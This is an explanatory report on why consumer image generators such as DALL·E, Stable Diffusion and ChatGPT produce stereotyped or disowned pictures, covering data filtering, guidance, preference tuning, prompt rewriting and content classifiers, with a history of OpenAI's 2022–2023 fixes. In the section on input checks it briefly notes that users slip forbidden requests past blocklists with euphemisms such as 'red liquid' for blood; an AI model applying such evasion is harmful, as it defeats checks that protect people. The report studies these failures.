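# Value alignment failures in consumer image generators and their causes

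## How image generators are built and what counts as a failure

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Consumer versions are built into chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. OpenAI says its users make 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Since 2022 these products have repeatedly made pictures that their developers disowned or much of the public rejected. Examples include stereotyped pictures of professions, the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Gemini drew in February 2024, and sexualised edits of photographs of real people. Such pictures are value alignment failures, meaning outputs that contradict what the developer intended, what society expects, or both.

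The cause of a failure is often hard to find because a consumer image generator is a chain of components that different people built for different reasons, and the user sees almost none of them. A request such as "a portrait of a doctor" does not specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show all three, and any component in the chain may determine them.

### Captions and the data filter

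An image generator learns from pairs of images and captions, so the people who photographed doctors and captioned the photos are the first to influence how it depicts a doctor. The developer then chooses which collections to use. For DALL·E 3, its 2023 generator, OpenAI combined public and licensed sources, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also lists material that users and human trainers provide.

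If most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, the model learns that association, even if nobody involved has a view about who should practise medicine. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, expected models to rely on correlations in their training data wherever a prompt leaves a detail open. For example, "a boss addressing workers" might yield a boss with masculine features. They also noted that English makes the problem worse, since a sentence about a boss or a doctor need not mention the person's sex.

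Before training, developers run the collected images through a data filter, a classifier that removes unwanted ones. They decide what counts as unwanted and how high an image must score on the classifier to be removed. Both decisions have side effects. For example, OpenAI found that its filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of images of women.

### Diffusion, and why guidance narrows the results

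Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise, using the picture's caption as a guide. The developer repeats this many times, with amounts of noise ranging from slight to almost total. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise given a prompt such as "a portrait of a doctor", removes a little of it, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is a picture of a doctor, and which doctor it shows depends on the starting noise.

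On its own this process tends to produce pictures that vary a lot and match the prompt loosely. Developers therefore add classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the caption at random, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. Write $z$ for the noisy picture, $c$ for the caption and $\epsilon$ for the network's noise estimate. At each step the program then uses

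$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

where $w$ is the guidance strength, and $w=0$ means no guidance. The same formula can be rearranged as $\epsilon(z) + (1+w)\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$. In words: take the estimate for a picture of anything, find the direction in which the word "doctor" shifts it, and go further in that direction than the network's own estimate would. (Others write $s$ for $1+w$, as *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) does.)

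The loss of variety follows from what this does to the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$ measures how typical a picture is of its caption: how much more common it is among doctor pictures than among pictures in general. Guidance samples, roughly, from

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid c) \;\propto\; p(z \mid c)\left(\frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z)}\right)^{w}$$

This is only approximate, because the network's estimates need not match any real probability distribution, as Ho and Salimans say themselves.

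Suppose, for illustration, that men appear in 70 per cent of the doctor pictures and 50 per cent of all pictures of people, and ignore every other difference between pictures. With $w=1$, men get a weight of 0.7 × (0.7/0.5) = 0.98 and women get 0.3 × (0.3/0.5) = 0.18, so about 84 per cent of the generated doctors are men. With $w=3$, about 97 per cent are men. This is bias amplification, a skew in the outputs that is larger than the skew in the training data. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes doctor pictures from other pictures, so it doesn't always favour the majority. If men made up 80 per cent of all pictures of people but still 70 per cent of the doctor pictures, guidance at $w=1$ would raise women's share of the doctors from 30 per cent to about 42 per cent.

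The general loss of variety is well measured. Ho and Salimans raised $w$ from 0 to 4 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, rose from about 54 to 260. Another, which measures the distance between the generated set and the real one, was best at 1.55 with very light guidance and worsened to 26 at the strongest setting. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, where measures of diversity fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Neither experiment counted men and women, so the inference that less variety means fewer women doctors depends on the arithmetic above and on how skewed the data already are. Ho and Salimans warned that lower diversity could do harm in deployed models when the data under-represent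 some groups. Developers usually set $w$ to get sharper pictures that fit the prompt, and may not think of it as a decision about how people are represented.

### Preference tuning

The trained model then goes through preference tuning, which is further training towards outputs that score highly in comparisons. *SPROUT* (2026) describes comparisons that come from human annotators, hand-made scoring rules, or reward models, which are programs that learn to predict which of two pictures people would choose. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one large collection used for reward models, with 798,090 human choices between pairs of images.

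*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of picture $x$ for prompt $y$, and the second term penalizes moving away from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When $\beta$ is small, the tuned model can move far from the original to reach a higher score. The developer chooses $\beta$ and writes the instructions for the raters, whose taste shapes the score.

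Raters' taste covers more than picture quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that four reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The effect was weaker in a fifth, ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. This suggests that the wording of raters' instructions matters, although the paper notes that flaws in its edited test images might explain some of the pattern. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), which is about video generators, reports gender and ethnicity biases in the preference data themselves. Raters who keep choosing the more attractive of two pictured doctors help shape how a generator depicts doctors. However, these studies tested published reward models, and the private ones behind consumer products could behave differently.

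### What happens to the request

After a user types a request, the product may change or expand it before the image model receives it, usually without showing the user. This is called prompt rewriting. In the ChatGPT of late 2023, a request for "a portrait of a doctor" went first to GPT-4, a language model that had been given a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the developer. GPT-4 then wrote a longer prompt and sent it to DALL·E 3. In an invented example, the doctor might become "a South Asian woman in her fifties in a sunlit clinic".

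OpenAI had several reasons for having GPT-4 rewrite users' prompts. Detailed prompts give better pictures, and rewriting lets the developer remove the names of public figures. OpenAI also reported that, without intervention, DALL·E 3 disproportionately drew people who looked White, female and young, so it tuned GPT-4's instructions to ask for more varied people. This value choice is written in a few sentences of ordinary English, which staff can edit without retraining the image model. On OpenAI's internal scale of desired behaviour, the tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, and adding a second language model to check the prompt raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience.

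Rewriting can also introduce stereotypes. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, compared original and rewritten prompts in two OpenAI systems and one from Google. Rewriting added words like "snow" and "pine" to requests set in Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics. To test whether rewriting caused stereotypes in the images, the researchers gave both versions of each prompt to two open image models that have no rewriting layer. "Kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, since the image models produced some stereotyped markers from the original prompts too. The main causal test covers four English-speaking countries and one rewriting system, so it shows that rewriting can cause stereotypes but not how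 much it contributes in general.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied how the system prompt affects demographic skew. They tested eight image models and found more skew in the four that process prompts with a language model. That comparison is weak evidence by itself because those four differ from the others in many ways. They got better evidence by removing the system prompt, which weakened the gender associations in the model's internal representation of neutral prompts such as "A botanist".

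Newer products separate the two models less clearly. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced the system in which GPT-4 passed prompts to DALL·E with image generation inside GPT-4o, a single model that handles both text and images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in the model's architecture and able to draw on everything the model knows. It is autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, whereas DALL·E used diffusion. Failures are easier to trace in the older design because a written prompt passes between the two models, and an investigator can read it if the developer allows access. A single model can determine the doctor's sex without producing a written prompt that shows it.

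Newer models still rewrite prompts, however. Urman and colleagues found rewriting in GPT-Image-1.5, one of these models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that searches the web and reasons from a basic prompt to a finished picture. Mediasat reports that developers who use Images 2.6 can set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it.

Blocklists and classifiers look for forbidden requests before an image is generated, but users can get round them with harmless words, such as "red liquid" for blood. An output classifier then inspects the finished image and can block it. The developer decides what these checks forbid and how many missed violations and false alarms to accept. In OpenAI's DALL·E 3 experiments, the final classifier for racy images caught 88.1 per cent of them on one test set and wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the acceptable ones.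 A wrong flag is a form of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, such as an anatomy teacher's request for a diagram, as if it were harmful.

An output classifier that checks one picture at a time cannot detect a stereotype that appears only across many pictures, such as a generator showing doctors almost always as men. Whether a single picture is offensive can also depend on its prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a portrait of a Black woman, which is harmless alone but may reproduce a stereotype if the prompt was "an angry person".

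### No neutral doctor

An image generator has to fill in details that an under-specified prompt leaves out. A realistic portrait of a doctor, for example, has to show a particular person even if the prompt doesn't describe one. The developer can let the training data determine who appears, match the demographics of the medical profession in a chosen country and year, or aim for an even spread across groups.

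Hutchinson and colleagues proposed two ways to handle an ambiguous prompt. One is to keep the picture as vague as the words, for example by showing a stick figure or a doctor facing away from the viewer. The other is to return a varied set of pictures. They thought the second more practical, but conceded that someone must still decide which possibilities belong in the set. It works best when the user gets several pictures. If a product returns only one, the variety exists only across users, and each user sees a single doctor and may wonder why they got that one.

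OpenAI chose to vary the people in a group when the prompt doesn't specify its make-up, and acknowledged that the result may not match the population of any actual place. This approach risks overcorrection, which means adding variety where the request or the facts call for a particular kind of person. For example, variety suits "a portrait of a doctor" but is mostly out of place in "a portrait of a surgeon in Napoleon's army".

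### Two tests of failure

An image generator's output can fail by the developer's intent, by social expectation, or by both. Suppose a developer wants half the doctors in its pictures to be women, but a badly worded instruction produces two women for every man. Users see nothing wrong with the pictures, so the product fails only by its developer's intent, and the developer has a bug to fix. Suppose another developer wants its doctors to mirror the training pictures, and the product does this as designed, making nine in ten of them White men. Patients and medical schools object, so the product fails only by social expectation, and the developer would have to change its goal to fix it. A product fails by both standards if its rules forbid sexual content but it answers a plain request for a doctor with a half-dressed one.

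Neither test is easy to apply. Usage rules and system cards published before an incident are good evidence of what a company intended. A later apology is weaker evidence, since a company under criticism has a reason to disown something it chose. Laws, surveys and complaints are evidence of social expectations, but people disagree, so anyone who calls a picture a failure has to specify whose expectation it broke. Errors that only show a lack of skill, such as a stethoscope with three earpieces, are defects but don't count as value alignment failures under either test.

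This report treats misuse separately because the program does what the user asked. When someone uploads a photograph of their doctor and asks for a sexualised version, the resulting picture is a value alignment failure if the developer's rules forbade it or the public thinks the developer should have prevented it. A rude cartoon of a health minister doesn't count, because the rules allow it and most people tolerate it.

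The layers differ in the failures they can cause:

| Layer | Who decides | Failure it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captioned training images | Photographers, caption writers, staff who choose the sources | Stereotyped defaults |
| Data filter | Staff who set categories and thresholds | Too few pictures of some groups; harmful imagery left in |
| Diffusion with guidance | Engineers who set $w$ | Bias amplification |
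| Preference tuning | Raters and those who instruct them | Idealised faces, raters' biases |
| System prompt | Staff who write the instructions | Overcorrection, or one skew across many requests |
| Prompt rewriting | A language model, within its instructions | National stereotypes, details nobody asked for |
| Input checks | Staff who write the rules | Over-refusal; forbidden requests in harmless words |
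| Output classifier | Staff who set the threshold | Over-refusal; harmful images that reach the user |

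## 2022: OpenAI filters the data and adds hidden words to prompts

OpenAI took two measures against bias in DALL·E 2, the image generator it first opened to outsiders in April 2022. It corrected the training data for a skew that its own data filter had caused, and published enough detail for readers to redo the calculations. In July, it also began adding hidden words to users' prompts. OpenAI said so little about this second measure that users had to work it out from pictures of people holding signs.

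### Filtering out sex and violence

OpenAI said it trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, instead says the model used more than 650 million licensed images and did not rely on the internet. OpenAI kept the dataset secret, so outsiders couldn't check which account was right. Some academics complained that the secrecy also kept them from finding out what caused the stereotypes in the pictures.

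Before training, OpenAI removed images of graphic violence and sexual content. It expected that a model trained on them would produce such pictures on request, and perhaps sometimes in response to innocent prompts. Staff wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifier by active learning, in which its current version helps determine which images people label next.

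Staff did this in two ways. To reduce false alarms, they set the classifier's threshold so loosely that most of the images it flagged were harmless, then had people label the flagged images. To find harmful images that the classifier missed, they trained hundreds of versions of it on different splits of the labelled data and noted which harmful images these versions tended to miss. They then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those too.

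Finally, OpenAI decided how strict to make the filter. Recall is the share of harmful images that a filter catches, and precision is the share of removed images that are harmful. A stricter filter usually has higher recall and lower precision. OpenAI preferred recall because a developer can train the model on more pictures later, but it is much harder to remove what a model has already learned. As a result, the filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, or more than ten million pictures, most of which didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

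This reasoning works well if the harmless pictures that the filter discards resemble the harmless pictures that it keeps. They did not.

### Fewer women

To see what the filter had done, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. Both used the same settings, so the training data were the only deliberate difference, which made this a good way to find the filter's effects. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content, as OpenAI had hoped. But when given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

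OpenAI called this side effect unexpected, although it had some warning. *GLIDE* (2021), which introduced the earlier generator, reported that a model trained on filtered data kept the biases of its dataset and might even amplify them. But that filter had removed pictures of people, so the finding gave no particular reason to expect fewer women. Joanne Jang, DALL·E's product manager, later told NPR that removing sexual images had caused a significant drop in women in the pictures DALL·E generated as well.

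OpenAI suggested two explanations. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more women. Or the classifier may be biased, for example if it flags a woman in a swimsuit but not a man in one. A better classifier would fix only the second problem. OpenAI didn't separate the two, and its 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 still gave both.

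For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied more on specific ones, such as those for graphic sexualisation. It reported that the change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. So better-targeted filters could partly avoid the problems caused by the 2022 filter's low precision.

OpenAI also measured the skew directly. The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so staff could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 per cent and the frequency of "man" by 6 per cent.

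This confirms the direction of the bias, but the numbers seem too small to explain the change in the pictures of CEOs. If the captions had mentioned women and men equally often, filtering would leave 86 mentions of women for every 94 of men, so women's share would fall from 50 per cent to about 48. A loss that small, spread evenly over the dataset, wouldn't turn "more men than women" into "almost exclusively men". Guidance wouldn't magnify an even loss either, because it exaggerates only what distinguishes pictures of CEOs from other pictures.

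The filter may have removed pictures of women in business at a much higher rate than pictures of women in general. Or the sample of CEO pictures may have been small, making the contrast look starker than it was. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO prompt and described its observations of the two models' pictures as anecdotal.

### Weighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI wanted to keep the filter but undo the skew, so it made some of the remaining pictures count more than others during training. It explained the idea with an example about cats and dogs.

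Suppose a dataset has 100 cat photos and 100 dog photos, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so a model trained on the result would probably draw cats about twice as often as dogs. If every dog photo counts double in training, the 25 dogs have as much influence as the 50 cats.

With real data, nobody can list every kind of picture and look up how much of it the filter removed. But there is a way to estimate the weights without such a list. Write $p_u(x)$ for the share of the unfiltered data that consists of pictures of kind $x$, and $p_f(x)$ for the same share in the filtered data. Training reduces a total error, to which each picture contributes a loss $L(x)$. If each picture in the filtered data gets the weight $p_u(x)/p_f(x)$, then

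$$\sum_x p_f(x)\,\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}\,L(x) \;=\; \sum_x p_u(x)\,L(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average loss on the unfiltered data, so training on the filtered data with these weights moves the model towards the original proportions.

To estimate the ratio, OpenAI trained another classifier. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the two datasets and trained the classifier to predict which dataset each picture came from. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier of this kind gives

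$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x) = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)}$$

and the probability of "filtered" is the same fraction with $p_f(x)$ on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

$$\text{weight}(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

In the cats-and-dogs example, dogs fall from 1/2 of the data to 1/3, which gives them a weight of 1.5. Cats rise from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives them a weight of 0.75. Each dog image therefore counts twice as much as each cat image, as before.

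In OpenAI's other example, the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of having come from the unfiltered data and a 0.2 probability of having come from the filtered data, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Since the filter removed about 5 per cent of the data overall, a weight of 4 implies that it removed roughly three-quarters of pictures of that kind.

The method only works if the classifier is fairly weak. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining picture the same weight, because they all pass the filter, and nothing would change. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, its model for matching images with captions. Such a classifier can detect that pictures of dogs have become rarer without being able to identify which ones the filter would remove.

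OpenAI credited earlier research with a similar approach. In the experiments in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), classifier-based weights averaged above 1 for under-represented groups and below 1 for over-represented ones.

After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples that staff had found. Staff also counted the caption words again, multiplying each by the weight of its picture. The reductions for "man" and "woman" shrank until one word was only 1 per cent less frequent than before filtering and the other was 1 per cent more frequent. It isn't clear which word rose, because OpenAI's sentence lists the old figures in the opposite order from the words. The weights reduced the shift in frequency for most of the keywords that OpenAI checked.

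Weights can't restore everything, though. If a filter removes every picture of some kind, none are left to weight. If only a few pictures of women in some setting remain, counting each one four times still trains the model on only those few women.

The weights were meant to reproduce the unfiltered dataset, so they corrected only the bias that the filter had added. Even if they had worked perfectly, the prompt "a ceo" would still have produced more men than women, because the unfiltered model did that too. OpenAI called bias in the original data a difficult sociotechnical problem and put it outside the scope of the work. It could in principle have used the same mathematics to match a different collection, such as one with as many women as men among the CEOs, but someone would have had to decide what that collection should contain.

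### Red teaming and staged access

When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to its first users, its documentation acknowledged that the system still inherited biases from its training data and sometimes reinforced stereotypes. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that the documentation's examples included the prompts "CEO", which produced only White-looking men in business suits, and "nurse" and "personal assistant", which produced women. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vice that the company was working on ways to measure such biases and exploring whether fine-tuning could reduce them.

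In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 external researchers for red teaming, in which people or programs test a system for harmful or unwanted outputs. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. The preview began on 6 April, according to Offert and Phan's *A Sign That Spells* (2022). Vox reported that there were about 400 early users, made up of OpenAI's employees and board members, and academics and creative people whom the company had picked. They could use the system only for non-commercial purposes.

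Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the limited release by saying that developers can't predict many problems without real users. He also said some researchers were keen to release because rivals were catching up. Vox replied that everyone already knew about many of the problems, so discovering them was a weak reason to launch. That seems right about stereotyped professions, which OpenAI had illustrated in its own documentation, but it is less convincing about misuse, because users keep inventing new ways around the rules.

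*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced on 18 May that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 new users a week. Users had made over 3 million images by then. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30 per cent of those flags as violations. That comes to fewer than about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

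This is a low rate, but it doesn't measure stereotyping, since a picture of a White male CEO breaks no content rule. As a separate safeguard against bias during the preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces and to report problematic ones. Jang thought this had limited the harm. It must also have limited how much the public saw of how DALL·E 2 drew people.

Access then widened. On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people from the waiting list and give users the right to sell their pictures. By then, the company had banned uploading realistic faces and making likenesses of public figures. In September, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) opened the product to anyone who signed up and reported 1.5 million active users, who made over 2 million images a day. (That post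 dates the preview to March and the beta to June, which doesn't match OpenAI's own posts from the time.) Developers could build DALL·E into their own apps from 3 November, when OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users.

### The change of July 2022

On 18 July, two days before the beta, OpenAI announced a technique that would make DALL·E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't say what the technique was, but it said that early users' reports of biased images had helped to inform the change.

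The only result in the announcement came from an internal evaluation, in which users were "12x more likely" to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI published no sample size, list of prompts or underlying percentages. If "likely" refers to a simple probability, the starting figure was at most about 8 per cent, so users had rarely seen diversity in the old images. But the claim doesn't establish how often they saw it in the new ones, because it would fit a rise from 1 per cent to 12 per cent or from 8 per cent to 96 per cent.

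The evaluation also measured whether pictures looked diverse to users, not whether they matched the world's population, which was the stated aim. A set of pictures could look diverse while leaving out many groups. To test the aim, OpenAI would have had to count the people in many pictures and compare the totals with population figures. The result also doesn't show whether the added diversity suited the prompts or whether the image model itself had become less biased. Helen Ngo, an affiliated researcher at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had told Vox that spring that the industry had no standard way to measure bias, so OpenAI had no accepted test to report instead.

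Offert and Phan describe a more equal distribution of gender and race in pictures made after the change on 18 July. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reports that "CEO" produced almost only White men before the change and much more varied results afterwards. An outsider might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had retrained the model or found a better way to sample from it.

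### What the signs said

Within hours of the announcement, users found evidence for a different explanation, that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. Andy Baio posted the results of giving DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" the same day. Some of the pictures showed people with signs that read "woman", "black", "Asian" or "Africa". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a person with a text sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE". A stick figure came with the caption "BLACK MALE".

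The trick works because the prompt stops where the text of the sign should begin. If the system adds "black" to the end of "a portrait of a firefighter", the user sees a picture of a Black firefighter but not the added word. At the end of "a person holding a sign that says", the same word also completes the sentence, so the image model paints it on the sign.

DALL·E 2 could have produced the words without being prompted to, since a model has to put something on an empty sign, but two things count against this. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that in his experience such models rarely produce coherent text unless it is in the prompt. The words on the signs were also mostly terms for race and gender, which OpenAI had just said it was adjusting, when they could have been "stop" or "for sale". But users posted the pictures they found striking, so their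 posts don't show how often the system added words.

OpenAI then largely confirmed the inference. A spokesperson told New Scientist that when an "underspecified" prompt described a generic person, the system modified it to specify a race and a gender, "with weights based on the world's population". This was a very simple form of prompt rewriting. The company declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said that such secrecy leaves the public to speculate about what a developer has done and whether it could have done better.

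The word "accurately" in the announcement also obscures a value choice in the spokesperson's account. Weights based on the world's population would make about half of the firefighters in the images women, although most real firefighters are men. As OpenAI described it, the rule depends on whether the prompt states a race or gender. OpenAI mentioned no exception for prompts that imply one, for example by naming a place and a century.

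### A sticking plaster, and the case for one

Critics objected that the change left the model itself unchanged. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", because it added words to the user's prompt. Unlike most critics, they denied that the original pictures were a statistical error. They argued that DALL·E 2 had accurately reproduced the dominance of White people in Western images, and that the hidden keywords concealed this just as OpenAI was turning the model into a commercial product. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster that makes the system seem less biased while the society behind the data stays the same.

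Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, agreed with part of this. She told The Daily Beast that the fix was a "band-aid" and that the bias was still inside the system. But she thought it was better than nothing and preferred it to getting pictures of only White men. If stereotyped pictures do harm because people see them, changing the pictures reduces the harm even if the system is still biased. In response to the argument that AI should reflect the world as it is, she asked what is wrong with reflecting a better one.

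There are also practical arguments for the quick remedy. Correcting the original data would have required an agreed target and retraining, and a million new users would have gotten the old defaults in the meantime. The timing fits Offert and Phan's commercial reading, but it also fits OpenAI wanting to fix a known problem before more people encountered it.

The critics are right that leaving the model unchanged matters in practice, because the added words help only when the system adds them. If the system doesn't recognise that a prompt calls for a person, as it might not with "a busy operating theatre", the model returns to its old defaults. The added words can also appear in the image itself, as they did on the signs. Neither problem makes adding the words worse than doing nothing.

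Hiding the added words from users is harder to defend. OpenAI could have shown them and kept most of the benefit, although some users would presumably have deleted them.

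## 2023: Stereotypes are measured and a language model begins rewriting prompts

Outsiders could study stereotypes in Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, more closely than in DALL·E 2, because anyone could download the model and search the public collection of images it learned from. Researchers and journalists generated thousands of pictures of workers and counted the people in them by gender and ethnicity. They found strong skews, but had a harder time establishing whether the model had made them worse or only copied them from its training data. In October 2023 OpenAI published the system card for DALL·E 3, which used GPT-4 to rewrite users' prompts to describe more varied people.

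### Counting people who don't exist

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion short prompts that mentioned no race or sex, such as "A photo of the face of a terrorist", and made 100 pictures from each. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A thug" produced dark-skinned men, and "an attractive person" produced faces close to a White ideal, with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. The researchers wanted to draw attention to striking cases, so the results show that ordinary words can trigger stereotypes but not how often they do.

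The team also tested ten occupations and compared the pictures with US labour statistics for 2021. By their count, 99 per cent of the pictured software developers were White, compared with 56 per cent of real ones. All the pictured nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. In the US, cooks are more likely than chefs to be White, but most of the pictured cooks were non-White and most of the pictured chefs were White. The model thus exaggerated some real imbalances but reversed this one, in a way that matched the higher pay and prestige of chefs.

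The researchers used CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to classify the people in the generated pictures by race and sex. CLIP converts a picture into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The researchers took photographs of real people who had stated their own race and sex, and computed separate average vectors for White, Black and Asian people and for men and women. They then assigned each generated picture to the race and the sex whose average was closest to the picture's vector.

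This method always assigns a category, even when none fits well, and it has no category for someone of mixed race. The reference photographs all showed neutral expressions, so a grinning chef in a tall hat might end up closer to one average than another for reasons unrelated to race. CLIP also has biases, and because it is a component of Stable Diffusion, it is not an independent measure of that system's output.

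Bianchi and colleagues accepted that an invented face has no true race or sex, and said they were measuring how the model itself categorises people. The 99 per cent therefore describes CLIP's vectors, while the 56 per cent describes how real developers identified themselves in a survey. With this mismatch, a gap of five percentage points would mean much less, but I would not expect a gap of 43 to disappear under a better method, especially as the researchers also saw almost only pale faces when they looked at the pictures.

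In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 on 146 professions while trying not to assign a race or sex to anyone pictured. For comparison, they also made 2,040 pictures from prompts that combined different words for ethnicity and gender, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". A program sorted these pictures into 24 groups by visual similarity, without using the prompts, and the researchers checked which group each pictured worker most resembled. Forty per cent of all the pictured workers were matched to the largest group, which consisted mainly of pictures from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender.

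They then ranked the professions by the share of women among real US workers and divided them into fifths. The table compares that share with the percentage of pictures in groups where "woman" was a leading word in the prompts.

| Professions | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth with fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
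| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Fifth with most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the most male and most female professions, but showed too few women in the more balanced ones. DALL·E 2 showed far too few in all but the most male professions, where the real share was already low. It also did worst on race. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1 per cent of the real workforce was Black, but only 4.5 per cent of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into the groups associated with the word "Black", compared with 16 to 17 per cent for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

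Grouping pictures by resemblance avoids a forced label, but it makes the comparison with labour statistics less exact. A picture of a woman can be placed in a mostly male group, so the percentages in the table are not exactly percentages of women. As a check, the researchers had one program caption the pictures and another answer a question about each person's appearance, then counted words like "man" and "woman". Women made up about 20 per cent of the gendered captions for DALL·E 2, 33 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2 and 38 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with an average of 47 per cent in the real professions. The question-answering program gave similar results, although it used a gendered word for fewer than half of the pictures. Both programs have their own biases, but the two approaches ranked the three systems in the same order.

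DALL·E 2's last place is surprising, because OpenAI had begun adding hidden words to prompts in July 2022 to make the people in its pictures more varied. Bianchi and colleagues had seen a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features when they prompted DALL·E with occupations. They looked only at the first page of results, so they may have seen too few pictures to judge. It is also possible that OpenAI didn't apply the technique to the developer interface that Luccioni and colleagues used. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't check this or even be sure they were testing the same model from one day to the next.

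They also tested 11 popular generators that other developers had made by training Stable Diffusion further. Some produced more diverse pictures than others, even though all 11 had the same origin. This suggests that later training can change a skew considerably, so the original dataset can't fully explain a finished product's pictures.

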